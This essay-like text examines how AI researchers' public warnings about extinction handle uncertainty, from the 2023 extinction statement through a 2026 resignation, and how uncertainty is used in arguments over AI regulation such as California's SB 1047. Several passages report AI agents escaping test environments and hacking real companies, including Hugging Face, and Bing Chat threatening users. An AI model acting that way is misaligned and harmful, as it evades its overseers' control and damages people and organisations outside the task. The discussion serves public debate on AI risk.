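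The results after the reply and after a month would matter most. The unhedged version might win more support at first but lose it once an opponent pointed out that nobody could know such a thing. A speaker who expects opposition would then do better to give the range. If the unhedged version still won more support a month later, honesty and influence would conflict much as Schneider feared.

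## Public warnings by AI researchers from 2023 to 2026

AI researchers have issued warnings much like the five versions in that imagined experiment, though without a control group. These cases show which doubts the researchers kept in their warnings and which ones other people left out when they repeated them.

### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, most of the major figures in AI theory and development signed it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, and the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

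The statement includes no probability, date, specific policy or account of how AI might kill people, which made it easy to sign. Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Someone who put the chance at 1 percent could also have signed, because such a large loss can justify a warning even at a low probability.

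The drawback is that readers can't tell what the signatories believe about the risk. Sherman Kent's colleagues disagreed widely about what "a serious possibility" meant, and "the risk of extinction" is even vaguer. Campaigners have since cited the statement as proof of a consensus. *AI Strategic Deception*, by Westover and Blair, for example, quotes it to show "widespread agreement among tech leaders". The leaders agreed only about what deserves attention, which in Schneider's terms answers part of "what to do" but not "what are the odds".

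The statement contains no caveats. This gives it one advantage over a longer warning, because an editor who quotes it in full cannot make it sound more certain than its signatories intended.

### A long report and a blunt book

In November 2023, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England commissioned a scientific review that became the International AI Safety Report. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had signed the extinction statement. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, which appeared in February 2026. It describes the evidence for each risk and the gaps in that evidence. It notes that experts disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI, and it recommends no particular policy.

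The report's format resembles the IPCC's. But the IPCC can often attach a probability to a finding, and nobody has a comparable basis for estimating the chance of extinction from AI. Some researchers put that chance near zero and others above half. A single range would hide that split, so the report has to describe the disagreement. Like the longer works Schneider recommended, it mainly helps people who go looking for it.

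Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares took the opposite approach in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The title doesn't predict whether or when anyone will build such a system, but it states without qualification that everyone will die if someone does. The text limits this claim to systems built with "anything remotely like current techniques", a limit that readers who see only the cover will miss.

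The authors' institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants governments to halt the development of frontier AI worldwide. MIRI's 2024 communications strategy proposed "a short, powerful book for general audiences" and a detailed online reference for the nuance the book would have to leave out. Schneider had recommended the same arrangement, but he also wanted the short version to convey uncertainty, and the book's title conveys only urgency.

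The book's title isn't dishonest if its authors have almost no doubt that it is true. It would be an exaggeration from someone who put the risk at 10 percent, even if that person wanted the same policy. The title also loses some sympathetic readers. One wrote, in a discussion before the book was published, that he had ordered a copy and agreed that people should be honest about their beliefs, but did not think the title was true.

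### Coxon's resignation and two replies

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. He wrote on the social network X that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". In another passage, quoted in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private.

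That accusation resembles Hansen's account of glaciologists who seemed deeply worried in conversation but would not say so publicly. Each account rests on one person's memory of private conversations. People speak more loosely among friends, so their public wording may sometimes be closer to their considered view. But two of Coxon's colleagues supported him within hours, under their own names.

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger personally put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

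Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, began his own thread by saying that he was writing in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly in the next few years, and that more senior employees were generally more worried. One reason he gave was that developers cannot program an AI system to behave as they would like and can only nudge it towards better behaviour. Another was that systems from several companies had recently hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies, although nobody had asked them to.

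The table sorts these warnings by Schneider's three questions, with a column added for timing.

| Warning | What can happen | What are the odds | By when | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 statement | Extinction | Not given | Not given | Treat the risk as a global priority |
| Title of the 2025 book | Everyone dies | Certain, if anyone builds superintelligence | Not given | Implied: do not build it |
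| Coxon | AI "could kill us all" | Not given | End of the decade | Researchers should call for different conditions |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Above 10 percent | Within ten years | Not given |
| Marks | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | Not given | Possibly the next few years | Slow down, as many staff want |

Coxon's "could" commits him to very little about AI, but his claim about people is much bolder. "The people building AI" suggests nearly all of them, and Marks generalized about "AI developers" in the same way. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought that many employees of the leading companies shared Coxon's views but was not sure they were a majority.

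Hubinger was the only one of the three to give a number, but he gave only a minimum. "More than 10 percent" could mean 11 percent or 90 percent. A range such as 10 to 30 percent would have been more informative, and experiments suggest that giving one would have done little to reduce readers' trust in him.

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that advances in AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. The second danger is part of the first, so it can't be more likely, and the answers evidently depended on how the question was worded or on who answered it. Hubinger's estimate is also considerably more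 alarming than its similarity to the survey figures suggests, because he counted only the death of all humans within ten years.

### Caveats lost in the retelling

Other people soon dropped some of the caveats. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger also considered current risks low. Neither VandeHei and Allen nor The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quoted that remark. Maxwell's headline also shortened "more than 10 percent" to 10 percent.

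Marks's caveats were also omitted or cut short. VandeHei and Allen left out his statement that he was writing in a personal capacity. Nolan kept it but ended the quotation before "or similarly bad outcomes", so Marks seemed to be talking about extinction alone. The computer scientist Cal Newport described the two men as "representatives of an American company". In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport called their rhetoric "deranged", but his title presented two employees' fears as a threat by their employer.

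Reporters tended to keep the word "personally" when they quoted Hubinger's estimate, probably because it was in the same short sentence as the number. His remark about current risks was easier to leave out. Speakers who want a caveat reported should therefore put it in the same sentence as the claim reporters are most likely to quote.

Coxon gave a similar caveat the next day, when he told CNN that he was scared by the prospect of AI making itself more intelligent, not by what the models could do now, as Zeteo reports. VandeHei and Allen also assured readers that nobody was warning of an imminent threat. That was only partly true, since Marks had written of the next few years. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers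 reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

### Whether anyone can check such a warning

VandeHei and Allen called these "vague warnings" that were "impossible to validate or appraise". They are right that nobody can validate Hubinger's number, and waiting will not help much. Suppose he puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at exactly 10 percent and a skeptic puts it at 0.1 percent. If humanity is still here in 2036, Hubinger will have given that outcome a probability of 90 percent and the skeptic 99.9 percent. An observer who began with even odds between the two estimates should then put the probability that the skeptic's is the right one at

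0.999 ÷ (0.999 + 0.9), or about 53 percent.

Ten years of survival would hardly change a careful observer's mind, though many critics would treat them as a refutation. The claim in the book's title is easier to test in principle, because a single superintelligence that left people alive would disprove it, but the test could kill everyone.

People can already appraise these warnings by examining the reasons for them. Outsiders can investigate whether AI systems really broke out of their test environments, as Marks said. They can ask Anthropic whether it has a plan for aligning superintelligence. Colleagues' agreement is also evidence, though mainly of what people at these companies believe. The accusation of vagueness fits Coxon's post best. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon named no project to shut down and no law to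 pass, and shared no emails or examples of negligence. She quoted the journalist Ian Krietzberg, who said that Coxon was revealing only public information. Forlini still thought the post had value, partly because a resignation with few details might make it easier for others to speak without carrying the burden of proof.

VandeHei and Allen also argued that it would be "reckless" not to take the warnings seriously, because people inside the companies have seen models that the public has not. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on trusting the speakers, so their motives matter. Some people took the posts for marketing ahead of Anthropic's planned stock market listing, though Coxon had left two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

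### What followed

Coxon's post had over 150 million views within two days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and reached about 1 million people in 48 hours. Politicians also responded faster to Coxon. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on legislation to pause AI development, and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

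Sharma had been blunt as well, so bluntness can't explain this difference. Lichtenberg points to timing. The public had turned against data centres during 2026, and the escapes from test environments had given people a concrete example of AI out of control. Hubinger's reply also gave reporters a number and a current employee to quote. Lichtenberg adds that a belief can spread just because people keep hearing it, which the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views isn't evidence of whether a warning is true.

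Christiano's response was more carefully conditional than most. "If we build superintelligence without more robust alignment," he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it." He added that most people could die in that case. He made a weaker claim about deaths than about control, and readers could disagree separately with either claim or with the condition.

### Whether softened warnings deceive

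People who fear AI had been arguing about such wording for years. In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, a London AI company, published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They complained that many people in AI safety privately wanted all progress towards human-level AI to stop, but publicly supported milder policies so that politicians would take them seriously. They considered this lying because it predictably misleads the public. Companies could then point to the milder policies as evidence that a safe way forward existed.

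In the most upvoted reply, a commenter accepted that hiding a belief could mislead people but objected to the word "lying". The commenter also pointed out that supporting a second-best policy is not dishonest. Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance, as long as they don't conceal their preference for $20. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a published conversation about the essay, OliviaJ agreed that people who hide their full beliefs make honesty harder for everyone else. But OliviaJ had held a similar view before moving to Washington, and had since become more sympathetic to people who work with the government.

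Both objections are sound, but they don't answer most of the complaint. An adviser who thinks extinction is likely but talks only about safety reports misleads listeners by omission, because they will underestimate how much danger the adviser sees.

Leahy and Alfour described Christiano's reluctance to call for a stop as "the loudest silence". They hoped that safety staff at the AI companies would one day say publicly that there was "more than a 10% chance we will all die". Nearly three years later, Hubinger came close to doing so.

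In 2024, MIRI gave three reasons for its bluntness: other organizations already offered a diluted message, the public was tired of political manoeuvring, and only the full message would lead governments to act on the scale MIRI wanted. It accepted that officials might dismiss it or stop inviting it in the short term. The first two reasons concern its reputation for honesty, while the third is a forecast about what would persuade governments, and MIRI acknowledged that it was probably making some mistakes.

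Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, offered some evidence for that forecast. Before the book came out, he and Yudkowsky sought endorsements from about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The sample is tiny, and Soares reported that most people who worked in AI and most elected officials declined to comment.

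Soares's other example was SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had urged its drafters to say plainly that it was about extinction. A friend who helped draft it thought a milder bill might have passed, but the legislature weakened it and the governor vetoed it anyway. Soares concluded that politicians had seen an ordinary attempt to regulate a growing industry, since nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He recognized that the veto fits both his explanation and his friend's. In 2023 a plainer bill might have failed sooner.

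Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, added that advocates worried too much about respectability, because most people and policymakers had never heard of the danger. By September of that year, many more of them had heard of it.

### The danger of sounding too sure

Other people who take AI risks seriously fear that extreme statements discredit the whole subject. In 2024, tlevin argued in *tlevin's Shortform* that radical proposals can make a speaker's allies look unreasonable too, while small reforms are hard to reverse and make the next step seem smaller. tlevin acknowledged that there was little systematic evidence on either side.

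Lambert made a similar complaint about the Coxon episode, which he called "very bad for the AI ecosystem". He expected people who want faster AI development to dismiss all safety work as the delusion of "doomers". He worries about AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure and about biological weapons, and saw little room left for people who share those fears but don't expect extinction. He thought it was useless to estimate the chance of annihilation, but also considered that chance too low to be worth discussing. That judgment is itself an estimate, and readers can't tell whether it means one in a hundred or one in a million.

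Jake Gold, a software engineer, argued in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science will take it for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. Axios similarly wrote that such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI company, but that outsiders hear a safety alarm, as if Boeing's head of safety had announced a one in ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe.

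Gold is right about how people hear the number. But if Hubinger had left it out, people would have had to guess what probability "could kill all humans" meant, and their guesses would have ranged from 1 percent to 80. It is better to give the number and explain what kind of number it is.

A speaker's own estimate of the risk also limits what they can honestly recommend. In the discussion of Soares's essay *A case for courage*, one commenter argued that someone who put the risk nearer 25 than 90 percent might not be able to say "this is ridiculous and should stop", because a badly designed halt could leave the world worse off. The commenter compared this with Iranian leftists who confidently argued that the Shah's regime had to end, without knowing what would replace it. Others replied that many people with such estimates still wished the race would stop but failed to say so.

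David Manheim, who writes about AI policy, criticized both softened warnings and slogans. In *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window*, Manheim (2026) argued that nobody can predict how one statement will change what it is acceptable to say years later. For years, he wrote, people in his own movement, himself included, spoke of "global catastrophes" when they meant extinction. Then AI improved, and outsiders began discussing extinction without that preparation. He also cited the slogan "Defund the Police", which some activists hoped would make smaller reforms look moderate, but which opponents used against politicians who had never supported it. His advice is usually to say what one thinks is true. He admitted that his history of AI warnings was the kind of story people tell after the event. His argument counts equally against MIRI's confidence that only the full message would work.

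Much of this dispute conflates which danger to name with how certain to sound. Soares's case is strongest on the first. He criticized people who fear superintelligence but talk to officials about AI helping terrorists make biological weapons or Iran make nuclear material. By courage he meant naming one's real concern, and he conceded that seeming arrogant or overconfident can provoke a backlash. He thought a person could show courage and still tell a senator, "you don't have to agree with me". A commenter noticed that his examples of good statements were in the first person, such as "I don't think humanity should be doing it". This wording labels them as personal judgements, as Schneider recommended.

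The critics' case is strongest on the second choice. Coxon mentioned the end of the decade, so from 1 January 2031 opponents will be able to call him a failed prophet, although this would be unfair because he said only "could". Hubinger is less open to that charge, because an estimated risk of 10 percent still leaves survival as the likely outcome. No experiment has tested how a false alarm about AI affects trust, but people who admitted uncertainty about vaccines in advance lost less trust when the evidence changed. A speaker can therefore warn plainly of extinction without claiming to be sure of it.

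### A brief and honest version of Hubinger's warning

Hubinger's post is a good candidate for Schneider's remedies because it was already short and fairly candid. It gave the odds and labelled them as personal. It did not mention that other researchers disagree, and it left open whether he thought anyone should change course. Someone with his views could have written:

"Today's AI is unlikely to kill everyone, but the AI we are trying to build might. My guess is that the chance of this within a decade is better than one in ten, though nobody can measure it and some researchers say it is close to zero. We have no plan yet for controlling such systems, and I think the risk is too high."

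This has 59 words, eight more than the original, and takes about 24 seconds to read aloud. The first, second and fifth sentences cover what can happen, the third and fourth give the odds, and the last is a value judgement that listeners can reject without rejecting the rest. The last sentence is invented, since Hubinger's post did not say how much risk he would accept. If he had an upper limit in mind, "between 10 and 30 percent" would be better than "better than one in ten".

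An editor could still cut the fourth sentence. The speaker could prevent this by putting the doubt into a metaphor, as Schneider did with the dice. Axios's aircraft comparison conveys alarm, but airlines have long accident records, so a one in ten chance of disaster sounds like a measurement. A better image is the first flight of a new kind of aircraft with everyone on board. Some of its engineers put the chance of a crash above one in ten, and others say it is almost zero. This image includes the disagreement and the lack of experience, and it gives a reason to keep the aircraft on the ground until the engineers know more.

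Schneider's other remedy was to write at several lengths. The post could have linked to a thread like Marks's, which gave the reasons in five short points, and the thread could have linked to the International AI Safety Report for the evidence and the gaps in it. All three existed in September 2026, but different people had written them for different purposes, and most people who saw the number did not see the thread or the report.

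The fuller version might have spread less widely. Forlini thought that Coxon's "authoritative confidence" and Hubinger's quick agreement had underlined how serious the matter was. A sentence about researchers who say "close to zero" would have weakened that impression. If it had reduced support as much as mentions of disagreement did in the earlier experiments, about five fewer listeners in a hundred would have responded favourably. The experiments can't show how many fewer people would have shared the post.

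## How uncertainty is used in arguments against AI regulation

Anyone who warns honestly about AI catastrophe has to admit that nobody can measure the risk and that researchers disagree about it. Opponents of regulation can cite these admissions as reasons not to legislate. This argument became prominent in 2024, when California's legislature passed a bill meant to prevent such a catastrophe.

### The dispute over SB 1047

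The bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest AI models to write plans for preventing catastrophes and submit them to the state attorney general. Developers would also have needed a way to shut down models under their control, and the attorney general could have held them liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

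On 7 August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to the bill's author, the state senator Scott Wiener, that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She contrasted these "hypothetical" risks with "demonstrable" ones, such as discrimination and misinformation.

Most of her other objections did not depend on how likely a catastrophe was. She objected that companies would have to follow official guidance that nobody had written yet, and she thought that liability for other people's misuse would stop companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and adapt. She supported the bill's protections for whistleblowers, but asked the legislature to put the bill aside for further study.

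According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024), Google, the open-source organization Mozilla and eight California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but insisted that any California rules "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He also complained that the bill ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous, which is an argument for a broader law. In a California State Senate press release, Wiener called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no basis in empirical evidence.

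Newsom's two demands conflict if empirical evidence means a record of past harm, because a catastrophe that has never happened leaves no such record. He asked three experts, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes (Courthouse News), to help develop a better approach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), produced by their group, resolved the conflict by defining evidence broadly. It recommended that policy makers use historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as well as observed harms. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers.

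Washington at first moved in the other direction. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, and later that year his administration published a plan emphasizing scientific progress and open models. The mood in Congress changed after AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of test environments in July 2026. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that members of Congress put questions to the industry and that Senator Bernie Sanders wrote a bill to "ban superintelligence".

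Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned against SB 1047. After the veto, he argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024) that governments should write new rules only once they understood AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. He pointed out that many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but that far more powerful models had since barely affected security threats.

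GPT-2 is a fair example of a false alarm. But Casado also wrote that "AI appears to be tremendously safe", citing self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and other useful products. These show that AI has benefits, but they are poor evidence about rare disasters. He wanted thorough research before anyone acted on the danger, but based his own claim of safety on a few examples.

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported a sudden increase around this time in calls for "evidence-based policy", many of them from people who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe. In this debate, the phrase usually means that binding rules should wait until the evidence of risk meets a high standard. The name makes the position hard to oppose, since few people want policy without evidence.

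### Why extinction estimates are weak evidence

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a much more careful case than Casado's. They accepted that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late, but argued that a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that no estimate of the chance of extinction from AI provides one.

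Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI rest on personal judgement, which varies enormously. Nobody has records of similar extinctions to work from, as an insurer has records of similar drivers. Astronomers have no record of an asteroid wiping out humanity either, but they can extrapolate from thousands of smaller impacts using well-understood physics. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 percent, with a median of 3 percent. The median for forecasters with excellent records on other subjects was 0.38 percent.

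Narayanan and Kapoor showed that comparing forecasters' track records doesn't tell us whom to trust about small probabilities. Imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second exaggerates every danger less likely than that, some enormously. Yet when such a danger fails to happen, a forecast of 1 percent scores almost as well as one in a million.

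Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. On a common scoring rule based on logarithms, the better forecaster's average advantage is only 0.01² ÷ 4, or 0.000025 points per forecast, while luck moves each score by about 0.32 points. The effect of luck on the average shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts. If the two forecast different events, the advantage therefore becomes as large as the effect of luck only after about

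(0.32 ÷ 0.000025)² ≈ 160 million forecasts.

If both forecast the same events, luck affects them almost equally and the number needed falls to roughly 40,000, but nobody has a record that long either.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspected the estimates were too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They acknowledged that other biases could make the estimates too low, but left them out because they thought the burden of proof lay with those who wanted restrictions. That is a defensible value judgement, but someone who cares more about preventing a catastrophe could put the burden on the companies.

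They recommended that governments adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They opposed restricting AI development because they thought restrictions would probably increase the risk. A reader objected that uncertainty "cuts both ways", since someone who distrusts forecasts of extinction can't be confident that restrictions would make it more likely. The objection is sound, although it doesn't show that restrictions would help.

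A calculation with invented numbers shows which policies depend on the disputed estimate. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm. Requiring companies to report on their models would do 0.1 units of harm and reduce the chance of catastrophe by a tenth. Halting development would do 10 units of harm and halve the chance.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm prevented by reporting (cost 0.1) | Expected harm prevented by a halt (cost 10) |
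|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 3% | 3 | 15 |
| 12% | 12 | 60 |

The reporting rule is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 0.1 percent, so the middle half of the AI experts should all support it. The halt is worthwhile only if the chance is above 2 percent, so the same experts would disagree about it. Unreliable estimates are therefore a better argument against the halt than against the reporting rule.

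In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) made a similar distinction five days before Newsom's veto. The 17 researchers, including Narayanan and Li, argued that evidence of risk "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They warned that major laws written without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. But they also expected much riskier models in the near future and wanted better monitoring as soon as possible.

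Their best proposal was a blueprint matching possible events, such as a model gaining a particular dangerous capability, to policies governments might adopt in response. People who disagree about whether something will happen can still agree in advance on what to do if it does. Such an agreement would also make it harder to demand more evidence once the event had occurred. But the article did not specify any events or responses, so the standard of evidence remained undefined.

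### Rules that produce evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a high standard of evidence favours inaction because the available evidence is skewed. Companies decide which failures to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also harder to measure, and a system can work well until it suddenly fails. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth. Many AI researchers also work for the companies that regulation would affect, or have received funding from them.

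These are good reasons to think published research understates some dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right to suspect that forecasts of extinction are too high, because research results and personal estimates can err in opposite directions.

Casper and colleagues also compared the demand for proof with the tobacco and oil campaigns. They printed three calls for more evidence without naming the speakers and asked readers to guess which one was about AI. One came from a cancer doctor who testified about tobacco in 1965, another from Fred Singer's 1990 paper on climate change, and the third from a 2024 letter to Newsom by Lofgren and other members of Congress.

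The resemblance is weak evidence of a shared motive, because honest people also ask for more evidence when they have little. Removing the context also hides that Lofgren was citing evidence for a specific conclusion, as well as pointing to gaps. The 2024 passage said that "current evidence suggests otherwise". In her earlier letter to Wiener, the same words concern restrictions on open models, and she supported them with a government report that had recommended monitoring such models but not restricting them for the time being.

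In their more useful argument, Casper and colleagues distinguished two kinds of rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring documentation. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accepted that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but considered it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing knowledge.

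They listed 15 goals of this kind, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one as of February 2025. They expected companies to object to the burden, and answered that the leading developers had already promised to do much of this voluntarily. They also answered the objection that process rules lead to stricter ones, saying this would happen only if the information persuaded policy makers to go further.

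The boundary between the two kinds of rules is less clear than this suggests. An outside assessment can delay a product, and companies will design their systems differently if a court can later compare their safety records. SB 1047 combined safety plans, which concern process, with liability and a shutdown requirement. But the distinction does suggest a compromise, and SB 53 is close to it. Bommasani and colleagues had also suggested a registry and incident reporting. They differed from Casper and colleagues mainly over whether governments should require these measures immediately or study them first.

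They later moved closer together. In July 2025, Bommasani and a slightly larger group published an article in *Science*, which Stanford HAI introduced in *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*. The group recommended that governments protect outside researchers who test models in good faith and make major AI companies disclose more about their safety practices. It also acknowledged that the tobacco industry had used inconclusive studies to hold back regulation.

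### Scientific standards when the subject moves quickly

Ajeya Cotra is much more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor are, but she partly defended their demand for scientific evidence. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) compared science to a court that excludes rumours even when they are informative. Both institutions reach the truth more slowly than an ideal reasoner would. For example, Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much the planet would warm from carbon dioxide emissions, and she estimates that scientists took about another eighty years to reach anything like a consensus.

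She thought the slowness was generally worth accepting, because strict rules let people with different starting beliefs and conflicts of interest agree on some facts. If governments relaxed the rules, she expected "vaccine bans and other destructive crackpottery" sooner than thoughtful AI regulation. But she feared the same rules could be fatal in the case of AI, because the field changes faster than researchers can study it.

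Her example was a trial in which METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that the AI tools of early 2025 made experienced programmers slightly slower. When her colleagues tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, some programmers dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on because they did not want to be assigned to work without AI. Programmers were already using the next generation of tools by the time METR had a careful answer about the previous one.

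Agreement can require far more evidence than action does. Suppose one person puts the chance of some danger at 50 percent and another at 0.1 percent. A test then gives a result that is 100 times as likely if the danger is real. The first person should now be 99 percent sure, while the second should have a probability of

(100 × 0.001) ÷ (100 × 0.001 + 0.999), or about 9 percent.

They still disagree about whether the danger is real. But 9 percent is above the 5 percent threshold at which a warning was worthwhile in the earlier example, so both could support a precaution. Bringing the second person to 95 percent would have taken a result about 20,000 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Scientists may reasonably wait for evidence that strong before they announce a discovery, but it is a very demanding standard for a government deciding whether to take precautions.

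Cotra still hoped that researchers could agree soon enough to justify serious technical standards. They have plenty to study, and each new AI model provides more evidence. But she doubted that this evidence would ever be as solid as the evidence that tobacco causes lung cancer.

### Honest and politicized doubt

In 2018, Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, distinguished between two kinds of doubt about superintelligence. People express intellectual skepticism to understand the subject better, whereas they express politicized skepticism in public to achieve something else, such as preventing a regulation or protecting a research field's funding. Baum recognized that one statement can serve both purposes.

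Baum looked for politicized skepticism about AI and found little. Skeptics were not running advertising campaigns, and most of them argued politely in scholarly journals. Some academics may have wanted to protect their field's reputation, since exaggerated predictions had cost it funding before. A few technology executives who dismissed the danger also had commercial reasons to do so. In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), he reported "only hints" of AI companies spreading misinformation about their technology's safety, but thought the profits at stake could lead to much more.

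Profits and the political organization around them have since grown. In August 2024 a coalition sent Newsom a joint letter against SB 1047. The letter appears in both *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from the technology trade group NetChoice, and *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The coalition coordinated its message openly. Its main complaint was that the bill regulated how companies develop models instead of how people misuse them, a view someone can hold without doubting the danger. Government Technology observed that the House members who opposed the bill appeared to echo the arguments of Meta and the investor Marc Andreessen, which may be a sign of lobbying or just of agreement.

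The debate over AI regulation now also involves much more money. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a political fund called Leading the Future, with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

The public record shows organized opposition to AI regulation, which is normal in a democracy. It does not show that the opponents are less uncertain than they say, and in that respect it differs from the tobacco and oil documents. Those documents often took decades to come out, so the lack of similar ones about AI is only mildly reassuring.

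### Testing skeptics after the incidents of 2026

Outsiders can't see a skeptic's motives, but they can check whether the skeptic says what evidence would be enough, changes position when that evidence arrives, and discloses any interest in the outcome. These are tests of good faith, so someone who fails all three may still be right. The same tests apply to people who issue warnings, who should be able to say what would reassure them.

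In July 2026 skeptics had a reason to reconsider. According to The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the AI company Hugging Face reported a sophisticated cyberattack to the FBI, and the attacker turned out to be an agent powered by two OpenAI models that had escaped from a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then halted development and testing of its advanced models for two weeks, according to OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026). Common Dreams quoted an expert who asked what more evidence "we need", short of a serious real-world incident, to accept that AI poses a catastrophic risk.

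The incident is good evidence that an agent can leave its test environment and attack another company without anyone telling it to, and an honest skeptic who had doubted this should have changed their mind. It is much weaker evidence that AI could kill everyone, because the attack did no significant damage and people stopped it, so a skeptic could reasonably still have doubted that claim.

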